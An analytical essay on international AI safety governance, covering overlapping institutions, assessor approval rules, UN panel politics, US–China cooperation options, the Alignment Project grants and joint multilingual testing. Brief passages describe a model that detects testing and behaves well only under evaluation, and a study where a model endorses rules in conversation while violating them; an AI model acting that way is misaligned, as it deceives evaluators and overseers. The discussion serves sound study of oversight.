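*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011), the best-known defence of overlap, argues that a loose set of institutions can have advantages over any politically feasible single regime, mainly flexibility and adaptability. Governments that are willing and able to do more can go ahead in a narrow group without waiting for the rest. Many experiments can run at once, and only some need to succeed. Cihon and colleagues add that small, like-minded groups may respond faster than a universal body, and that the whole system would fail only if all its institutions failed together.

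Keohane and Victor's case for regime complexes is qualified. In slides for a 2010 lecture on the same subject, Keohane said that an optimal comprehensive regime would be better, but that regime complexes were the best available under the political conditions of the time. The advantages also depend on the quality of the complex. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, a good complex should be coherent, effective, clear in its rules, sustainable, accountable and well informed, and climate arrangements did not meet these criteria. Keohane and Victor saw little reason to expect the emerging complex to cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

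Evidence from other fields therefore supports both sides. Trade favours centralisation, but the WTO grew out of decades of looser agreements and had American backing. The landmine case shows that a second forum can break a deadlock, but the intellectual property case shows that it can also help powerful states get their way. Scholars picked these cases to illustrate arguments, and nobody can test whether a single strong institution would have handled climate policy better, so I would not put much weight on a general answer.

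The effect of overlapping mandates seems to depend on what the bodies do. If two panels publish different assessments of the same risk, readers can compare them. But a developer that needs approval from only one of two bodies to release a model can go to the more lenient one.

### Three assessors and the rule that joins them

A simple calculation shows how much the approval rule matters. Suppose that three assessors test each model before release. Each assessor passes an unsafe model with probability 0.2 and rejects a safe one with probability 0.1, and their errors on any given model are independent.

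If the developer needs only one pass, an unsafe model is stopped only when all three assessors catch it. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the model gets through with probability 0.488. If the developer needs all three passes, the model gets through only when all three assessors miss it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. With the same assessors and tests, an unsafe model is therefore 61 times as likely to get through when the developer needs only one pass.

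The rule also rejects many more safe models, about 27% of them, because all three assessors pass a safe model with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

| Rule | Unsafe model gets through | Safe model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor only | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Going from one assessor to three makes the public less safe if the developer can choose which result to use. Requiring a majority to approve lets through fewer unsafe models and rejects fewer safe ones than relying on a single assessor. The choice between a majority and unanimity depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold back a safe one. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, unanimity could be justified even if it rejects a quarter of safe models, especially if developers can fix problems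 and apply again.

A developer could also get an unsafe model passed by reapplying to the same assessor. If the assessor's errors were independent between attempts, submitting the model three times would give the same 48.8% chance of a pass as trying three assessors. If the assessor tends to repeat its errors, the chance is lower, but it stays above 20% unless the result is the same every time. A central body would therefore need a rule about repeated attempts even if it were the only assessor.

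Shopping among assessors is less of a problem where each assessor controls access to something valuable. An early draft of the climate paper (Keohane 2010) gives the example of an international convention on pollution from ships. Compliance rose sharply after the convention took effect because major ports could shut out ships that broke the rules. A lenient port was little use to a shipowner whose cargo had to go to a strict one. Large markets could discourage shopping among AI assessors in a similar way if each required its own approval. Any company that wanted to sell everywhere would then in effect face the "all three" rule.

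The independence assumption is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Assessors who use the same test will tend to miss the same faults. If all three always reach the same result, an unsafe model gets through 20% of the time under every rule, and two of the assessors add nothing.

Partial overlap also makes second opinions much less valuable. Suppose that common methods lead the three assessors to share, in effect, one result half the time, and that they otherwise err independently. The chance that an unsafe model passes all three is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, which is 13 times the chance with full independence. Under the "any one" rule, the same overlap reduces the chance that an unsafe model passes from 48.8% to 34.4%, because a developer gains less by shopping among assessors who agree.

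Assessors that use different methods can still miss the same problems. A model that can detect when it is being tested could behave well in all their tests. Assessors may also rely on the same data from the developer. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its own claims about capabilities. If national institutes and the OECD cite the same benchmark scores, their agreement shows little more than that they used the same sources. The Network's work on common methods is useful, but it would be safer if members kept some tests private from one another and ran some of their own design.

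### Rivalry inside the UN

Overlap among AI bodies is also a problem within the UN. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke describes UN entities competing for a shrinking pool of donor money, fighting over mandates, lobbying governments to take positions that strengthen them at other entities' expense, and interpreting procedural rules to suit themselves. Oweke saw this firsthand while representing a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The commentary names no specific incidents, and the bloc was a party to some of the disputes. But only a small share of UN training initiatives on AI involve more than one UN body, which is consistent with the account.

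When states negotiated the UN Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, the entities could compete to run its secretariat. CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital diplomacy, reports in its *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* that the first draft named the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), a new office in the UN Secretariat, as candidates. The draft of 4 June removed the names, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes, and asked the Secretary-General only to draw on capacities across the UN system. A later draft added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which the ITU and UNESCO lead together.

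Accounts differ on who runs the secretariat. Oweke writes that states were unwilling to give it to ODET and turned to the working group's wider expertise. Tucker and colleagues write that it sits within ODET. UN documents largely reconcile the two accounts. In the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly named no host and asked the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates", including from the working group. The United Nations now states that ODET and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, which includes members from the ITU and UNESCO. ODET therefore runs the secretariat in practice, although the General Assembly never gave it that role.

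The three entities that states removed from the draft thus do the work anyway. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they also reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates for the panel. Deleting their names seems to have shifted the decision from the negotiating states to the Secretary-General without changing the result much. The lack of new money probably contributed to this, since a secretariat that has to rely on existing staff will depend on the entities that already have AI specialists.

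It matters who runs the secretariat because its staff prepare papers and schedules and may help with drafting, so they can influence a report without any power to approve it. The UN says the secretariat's role includes "substantive support as requested by the Panel" but not directing the science. ODET also has policies of its own to promote. The UN's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, ODET's account of its work, presents the panel as the scientific part of a programme that also covers policy and capacity-building. Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the secretariat and the panel's scientific work. This seems sensible, though they offer no evidence that ODET has interfered. The panel's first thematic brief was about OpenAI agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, which suggests that the panel is not being steered towards safe subjects.

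The panel's mandate also overlaps with that of the international scientific report on advanced AI, which the British government and its partners launched outside the UN in 2023, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed dividing the work between this effort and the UN. The UN would produce a broad report every few years and involve governments closely, as the IPCC does, so that governments would accept the findings. Independent scientists would write an annual report on advanced AI alone.

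States instead set up the UN Scientific Panel to report every year as well, and governments don't approve its text. The British-led effort became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio was still its chair when the second edition appeared in February 2026, and the panel elected him co-chair a month later. The panel also covers AI's benefits and its wider effects on society, but the two now resemble each other more than Pouget and colleagues intended. The paper's suggestions for coordinating the two reports included shared experts, joint events and observer status, though it also warned against too much entanglement. A shared chair makes the reports less likely to contradict each other by accident, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with separate leaders.

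### The IAEA–WHO agreement of 1959

Organisations often manage overlap by agreeing to consult each other. The most disputed example is the 1959 agreement between the WHO and the IAEA, which both promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear energy. Under it, the WHO recognises that the IAEA has primary responsibility for research on peaceful atomic energy and its practical use, but keeps its right to deal with all aspects of international health work, including research. If either organisation plans a programme on a subject in which the other may have a substantial interest, it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement".

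Critics say this clause gave the IAEA, which promotes nuclear power, a veto over research into the harm radiation does. Campaigners held a vigil outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva for ten years from April 2007. They often cite a 1995 WHO conference on the Chernobyl accident, whose full proceedings never appeared. Hiroshi Nakajima, who led the WHO at the time, later told a documentary maker that the IAEA had the authority in atomic matters because of its link to the UN Security Council.

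The WHO denies that the agreement makes it subordinate or limits its independence, and says it has similar agreements with other UN bodies. The text mostly supports the denial. The duty to consult applies equally to both organisations, and no clause lets either stop the other's work. But the agreement has no procedure for cases where they consult and still disagree. A cautious official could easily read "mutual agreement" as requiring the other organisation's consent.

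The WHO has published a good deal on radiation since 1959, some of it unwelcome to the nuclear industry. In 2005, the IAEA, the WHO and other UN bodies jointly announced that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 people who had received the highest doses. A WHO report the next year put the possible toll at about 9,000 by including several million people in less contaminated areas. Also in 2006, researchers led by the WHO's cancer agency estimated that the accident might cause about 41,000 cancer cases across Europe by 2065. This estimate doesn't contradict the others, because it is for cases rather than deaths and covers far more people. In 2013, the WHO reported higher lifetime cancer risks for infants exposed in the most contaminated places around Fukushima. Japanese officials complained that it had exaggerated the danger.

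The charge of a formal veto looks wrong, because a veto that worked would probably have stopped some of these publications. A quieter influence is harder to rule out, because a study that nobody proposes leaves no trace. The WHO has long had few radiation specialists, and critics blame the agreement for this. Its member states' reluctance to pay for more would explain it equally well, so the charge of quieter influence remains unproven.

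*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and argues that a precedent can be a useful warning even when the technologies differ. A common objection to nuclear comparisons is that AI is a general-purpose technology and much harder to detect than a reactor. That objection matters even less here, because the dispute was about how two organisations worded an agreement. If an AI safety organisation signed a similar agreement with a body that promotes AI, it could ask for a deadline for consultation and an explicit right to publish afterwards. The other body could publish its objections alongside the findings.

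### Remedies and their limits

A lead-agency rule names one organisation to take charge of each subject. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the example of the United States, where a designated agency brings together the owners and operators in each sector of critical infrastructure. This saves time in an emergency because everyone already knows whom to call. The rule works less well when a problem involves more than one subject. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a cyberattack disrupts safety procedures in biological laboratories, and both a cybersecurity agency and a health agency could reasonably claim the lead. The 1959 agreement's wording on primary responsibility was a kind of lead-agency rule, and people have argued about it for decades.

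Courts can sometimes settle who has authority, but slowly. In 1993, the WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether a state's use of nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health. In 1996, the court declined to answer because the question lay outside the WHO's mandate, but on the same day it gave an opinion on a similar question from the General Assembly. Three years is a long time to wait in AI, so it would be better to assign leads by task, with one body responsible for incident alerts and another for test methods. Somebody would still have to decide who leads on cases that fall between tasks.

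Mengesha proposes a registry that could expose such cases in advance. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for responding to particular scenarios, and a public authority would look for gaps and duplication. The registry would need rewards or penalties to get useful plans, because companies have good reason not to commit to a specific response.

Joint committees go further, since their members produce a single text. The international basic safety standards for radiation, published in 2014, had eight sponsors, including the IAEA, the WHO and the International Labour Organization. National regulators didn't have to choose between competing rules. But every sponsor has to accept the result, which takes time and can encourage vague wording. Joint work can also hide disagreement. Many more people heard the figure of 4,000 deaths from the joint Chernobyl announcement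 than noticed the WHO's larger estimate. A joint AI committee should let its members publish separate views.

Mutual recognition of tests would save developers from repeating them, but it could reproduce the worst rule in the table. If a pass from any one assessor counts everywhere and the developer chooses the assessor, an unsafe model has a 48.8% chance of getting through. Assigning the assessor at random and allowing only one attempt would reduce that to 20%. If countries recognised failures as well as passes, a developer couldn't hide a bad result by going elsewhere. This would require a shared record of every test, including those a developer abandoned. Assessors could keep such a record only if national law or their agreements with companies allowed them to share the results.

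## Can it cooperate with rival groups of states?

Mutual recognition and shared test records both require governments to trust each other's institutes, and the two governments with the strongest AI developers are rivals. The United States belongs to the Network, which doesn't include China, and has stayed out of WAICO, which China founded. Both are members of the UN but want different things from it. An organisation that wanted partners in all three would have to find work that each side could accept, and might have to offer them different kinds of membership.

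### The Network, WAICO and the UN

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting every EU state, they cover 35 countries. WAICO's 29 original founders included China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

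The two groups are about the same size. Together they cover at most 73 of the UN's 193 members, so at least 120 belong to neither. The Network would bring experienced testers and links to American developers, while WAICO would bring links to the Chinese government and to many countries that have had little say in AI policy.

WAICO's founding agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Safety is part of its stated purpose but barely features in its announced plans. Sun and Zhou's Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), lists three priorities: helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that supply it, and supporting a fair system of governance in which the UN plays a larger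 role. None of these involves testing models or investigating incidents, though the capacity work includes joint research, which could cover safety if members wanted.

Sun and Zhou report that WAICO will explore cooperation with the UN and other international and regional bodies, and that joining it doesn't limit a country's dealings with anyone else. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has already tested this. He said at the launch that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two months later, he signed a call to explore a different international AI institution.

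In the plans, companies are mainly suppliers and partners. WAICO is supposed to encourage industrial cooperation, and Sun and Zhou add that membership will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development. This assurance probably helped attract members, but it makes WAICO an unlikely partner for inspecting developers. Most of these descriptions come from the Chinese government and state media, which had an interest in making membership sound easy.

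WAICO was also still being set up in late 2026. China's legislature approved the agreement in early November, before any other country had. Russia's government accepted it in a decision published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Yicai quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it would keep working to get the organisation operating. A partner that approached WAICO then would probably have dealt with Chinese diplomats rather than an established secretariat.

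### The proposals of 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a call for tighter control of frontier AI. The official list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has leaders or foreign ministers from twenty countries, plus the president of the European Commission. The other eighteen countries are Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

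A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The difference may come from a late signature or from counting Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed. Stanciuc also notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing.

The signatories asked UN members to build on existing international mechanisms, without naming any, and to explore creating a new institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. They also asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory" testing before release. Companies can't make testing mandatory for their competitors, so this would take national laws, and neither of the countries with the strongest developers signed. The signatories have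 some leverage through their markets. The EU already has binding rules for the most capable models, and a developer would find it costly to give up the EU, Canada and Australia together.

Fewer states signed the Paris declaration of 9 November, but it also includes companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, as did four civil society groups. The initial list did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. American companies signed although their government didn't, so companies can join even when their host government does not.

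The declaration builds on existing bodies much more explicitly than the September call. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and they recognise that the Network can help make test results comparable. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test tools and results. They did not settle who decides what counts as sensitive. If each company decides for itself, the repository could lack the results that outsiders most need.

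Of the Network's ten members, five signed the September call (counting the European Commission's signature as the EU's) and two signed the Paris declaration. Only Canada signed both. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed neither. The Network is an obvious place to do the technical work, but its members have not agreed on the political goals that work should serve.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested a different model, an international body for "technology stability". The proposal comes from one leader and has no list of signatories. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a forum of large economies, set it up in 2009 in response to the financial crisis. The board has no founding treaty and can't bind its members, which include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the United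 States, China and Russia. Members review each other's progress in applying agreed standards and publish the results.

Since 2011, the board has also published a list of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. National regulators then make those banks hold extra capital. An AI counterpart could list the developers whose models need the closest testing and leave national regulators to enforce that testing. Rival states could then agree on a standard without admitting each other's inspectors. The main difficulty is that many governments lack the strong legal powers over AI developers that national regulators already had over banks when the board began its work.

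Such a body might also start in the G20. Britain holds the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement that year, Stanciuc reports. At that stage there was no text to sign. The forum has the right members, since it includes all six major absentees from the September call. G20 governments also endorsed a set of AI principles in 2019, based on the OECD's, so they have agreed on general language before.

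However, the G20 works by consensus, so any member could remove a testing requirement from the text. The G20 also has no permanent secretariat, and Britain will hand over the presidency after a year. The most realistic result might be a request to an existing body, such as the Network, which Britain has coordinated since December 2025. Countries outside the G20 would then have reason to object that they had no part in the decision, although the African Union has been a member since 2023.

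The widest proposal came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who asked countries at a November summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His appeal needed no signatures and binds no state. An inclusive framework would need both the United States and China, and the existing UN process gives them two chances to discuss one before the deadline, at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and at the review of UN digital policy that September. But Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

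### What the United States and China want

The US government has been more willing to share methods than authority. It remains in the Network, but with conditions. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, says the United States takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An organisation that brought Chinese institutes into the Network's work would have trouble meeting the condition on authoritarian influence.

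The United States has been less supportive of bodies with wider membership. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The next month, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes in the General Assembly against appointing the members of the UN Scientific Panel. According to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". This leaves some room for cooperation on testing and incident response, but very little for an international body with powers over American companies.

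China's position is closer to that of the UN's broad membership. *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as an international public good and supports a central role for the UN. It also favours testing AI systems for risks and sharing information about threats. In 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, alongside the United States and Britain. It has endorsed safety work on paper several times, but it did not join the September call, and the organisation it founded has put access to technology first. China might therefore be more receptive to an offer of help with training and computing power than to a proposal for inspections alone.

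### How the Network dropped "safety" from its name

The Network shows how quickly a partner's priorities can change. Its members said in their founding statement of November 2024 that they aimed to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks, and planned to work on research, testing, shared guidance and including more countries. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

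In December 2025, members met in San Diego and replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It describes the Network's purpose as building a shared scientific understanding of how to measure and evaluate the capabilities of advanced AI. It also says that public trust is vital for the adoption of AI, but does not use the word "risk".

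This change is easy to overstate. The same ten members stayed, Britain took on coordinating them, and they published technical guidance in 2026. Measuring whether a model can attack computer networks is useful for safety whatever the project is called. Less political language may also have made it easier for the United States to remain. It has the most frontier developers, so its departure would have done far more damage than the change of wording.

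The narrower purpose could still affect alignment work. Capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment research also examines how it tends to behave without exact instructions. Members could fulfil the Network's new purpose while neglecting these tendencies. The Paris signatories named misalignment and loss of control as subjects for common evaluation and saw a role for the Network in this work, but most of its members have not endorsed that.

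An organisation that relied on the Network should therefore settle the details in writing. The agreement could specify which tests members will keep running and for how long, and give the organisation the right to keep using shared methods if a member leaves. Having at least two partners for any essential task would also be safer. These measures would not stop a new government from cutting an institute's budget or changing its instructions, but they would give the organisation more warning and alternatives to use.

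### Options for membership

The organisation can use different kinds of membership for different tasks. The more secret the information a task requires, the fewer members can reasonably take part.

Universal membership suits tasks that need little trust, such as agreeing on terms, defining what counts as a serious incident, and training officials. Countries are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Guterres made this argument at WAICO's launch, saying that every nation needs "a seat at the table". Some evidence also suggests that the United States and China can agree at this level. In March 2024 the United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July China sponsored one on building AI capacity. Each co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote.

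Those resolutions required very little of anyone. A body with 193 members couldn't keep the details of an unreleased model secret, so companies would be unwise to provide them. Such a body might also spend most of its time on access to technology, which many governments care about more than frontier risks. Even undemanding tasks don't guarantee American support, as the vote on the UN Scientific Panel showed.

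A small group of states could cooperate more closely. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Techniques for drawing out a model's hidden abilities help testers, but they could also help a rival build stronger systems. Companies may also be less willing to hand over a model if the results will be shared widely. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish this material from things that carry little risk, such as testing software, definitions of incidents, and lessons from setting up an institute.

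A club of American allies would leave out China, which would be a major omission. It could partly make up for this by testing Chinese models without China's help, since several Chinese developers publish their weights. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025. But such tests come after release, when anyone may already have a copy, and they reveal little about models a company keeps private. Countries outside the club would also have less reason to trust its findings, and China could respond by giving WAICO its own testers.

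A small club can still include rivals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, began in 1975 with seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China may likewise share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. A group with that single task seems more plausible to me than a general alliance on AI safety. It would have its own legitimacy problem, because countries without frontier developers could see it as a cartel that protects the two leaders' advantage.

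Observer status would let the Network involve particular institutes without admitting their governments. Adan and colleagues propose three tiers for the Network. Core members would have votes and access to all shared resources, associate members would join working groups without a vote, and observers would contribute to specific projects. Chinese university centres, technical organisations or prominent researchers could join in one of the lower tiers. They would see only what a project needed, so members could test the relationship before sharing more.

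Export controls complicate cooperation with rival groups of states. China's main counterpart to the national safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition that includes Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it controlled American technology. After the United States put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the same list in 2019, some American firms held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended, for fear of breaking the law. The Commerce Department wrote an exemption for standards work in 2020 and widened it in 2022. An AI organisation would probably need a similar exemption before its first joint project, and the American government would have to be willing to grant it.

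Beijing might also object. Sun and Zhou list sovereign equality among the principles for WAICO's members, and a government that insists on it may not let its institutes accept a lower rank than American ones. A reciprocal arrangement, in which Chinese institutes observed the Network's projects and Western institutes observed WAICO's, could make this easier because each side would accept the lower rank in the other's projects. Neither group appears to have offered this.

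The remaining option is scientific exchange in which researchers take part as individuals and states are not members. The UN Scientific Panel already works this way, and the UN General Assembly allowed no more than two of its forty experts to share a nationality or an employer. American export controls generally don't apply to published research, so scientists could compare methods, repeat each other's experiments and write joint papers with few legal obstacles. They can also continue this work when relations between governments are bad. This would be the easiest option to start with, though it would give the organisation no authority over developers and no right to see unreleased models.

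In 1986, during the Cold War, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor nuclear test sites in both countries. American scientists set up seismic instruments near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan that summer, while the two governments were still arguing over inspections. The project showed that monitoring on Soviet soil was practical. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it had the scientists switch off the instruments during the explosions. A government that tolerated joint AI research could likewise end outside access just before a developer finished its most dangerous model.

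## How do universities and research institutes extend its work?

Joint research requires less trust between governments than inspections do, and the organisation would need outside researchers because it could not hire enough of its own. It could pay them through a pooled fund, test models with national institutes, ask independent scientists to assess the published evidence, or bring researchers together in one laboratory. Britain and its partners already do the first three on a small scale, but nobody has yet built an international laboratory for AI safety.

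### Pooled grants

The main example of a pooled fund is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute had joined, and the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

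AISI sets broad research questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Seven outside advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund, according to AISI. They include Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

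Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and their approach. AISI staff judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and a proposal had to pass on all five. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which 101 were shortlisted. Each shortlisted team worked with a "research sponsor" from AISI for three or four weeks to improve its plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals without the sponsors, who might otherwise have argued for work they had helped to design, and a selection board made the final decisions.

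Sixty projects in eight countries won funding, about 7% of all applicants but 59% of those on the shortlist. The quick first review therefore eliminated most applicants, which saved hundreds of teams from writing full proposals that would fail. That review may also have favoured people who already knew how to describe their work in the field's terms, although the Project wanted to attract newcomers from other disciplines.

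The winners come from a wide range of fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what happens when designers make a system forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing an AI system that judges how reliable information is and has little agency. Under its rules, AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. The announcement of LawZero's grant names Bengio as the non-profit's founder but doesn't mention that he also advises the fund.

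Donors have some say over where their money goes. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that its grant does not influence selection and only lets the Alignment Project fund more proposals that reviewers had already vetted. This is plausible for the first round, because applications had closed five months before OpenAI's gift became public. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score full applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the British government can set their own grant terms. AISI's staff draw up the shortlist, so a donor can choose among the proposals on it but would have trouble funding one that AISI had rejected.

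*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that one donor, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, committed $1 million and is funding four projects at Canadian universities, each with $165,000 for a year and a possible second year. The Alignment Project is therefore partly a common fund and partly a common application process through which donors find projects they want to support. An international organisation could attract more national money this way, but it would still need some unconditional money for good proposals from countries that have no donor.

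The researchers own what they produce. In return, the Project receives a free worldwide licence to use and sub-license the results, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). In principle, the Project could pass the results on to AI companies, including its donors. The right to publish is less clear, because the Project settles any restrictions case by case, depending on who is paying. Start-ups may receive venture capital instead of a grant, and their investors may want to keep commercial details private. An organisation that funded research to build public knowledge would do better to guarantee publication, with a narrow exception for dangerous details.

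An early example of the work funded by the Project's grants is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026), which the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving also supported. The study tested midtraining, a technique that developers hope will make models behave well in situations their training never covered. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of general text and later fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. Midtraining adds a stage in between, in which the model learns from documents that describe the right principles or character.

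The team invented a task in which a model chooses ships for trading runs. They first trained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most profit always led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions could describe the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so an evaluator who only asked about their principles would probably have missed the change.

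Midtraining also helped only partly with rules that the documents covered but the later examples never demonstrated, raising compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Baines and colleagues conclude that the technique can't make up for serious gaps in later training. However, they worked from public descriptions of it and note that companies may do it differently. Only the companies know whether their own versions share the weakness that outside researchers found in the published method.

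The fund's future is uncertain. The British government said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later stated that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The technology news site DIGIT had already called £27 million a rounding error beside what companies spend on AI development. That comparison is a little unfair to theoretical work, since the average of about £450,000 per project can pay several researchers for a year, but it is fairer for experiments on large models. Failing to hold a second round may do more harm than keeping the first one small, because people who have left another field for alignment need to know there will be money for their next project.

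### Joint testing

In the Network's joint tests, government institutes agree on a topic, one of them leads, and each contributes its own staff. Universities and other outside bodies take part less directly, mostly by writing test questions. The Network has run three rounds of tests. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that in the early trials, people who knew the languages tested found errors in the automated scoring.

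The second round examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore led it, and eight other members took part, all except the United States. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe how the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model judged the answers, then people at each institute checked the judgments in the languages they knew.

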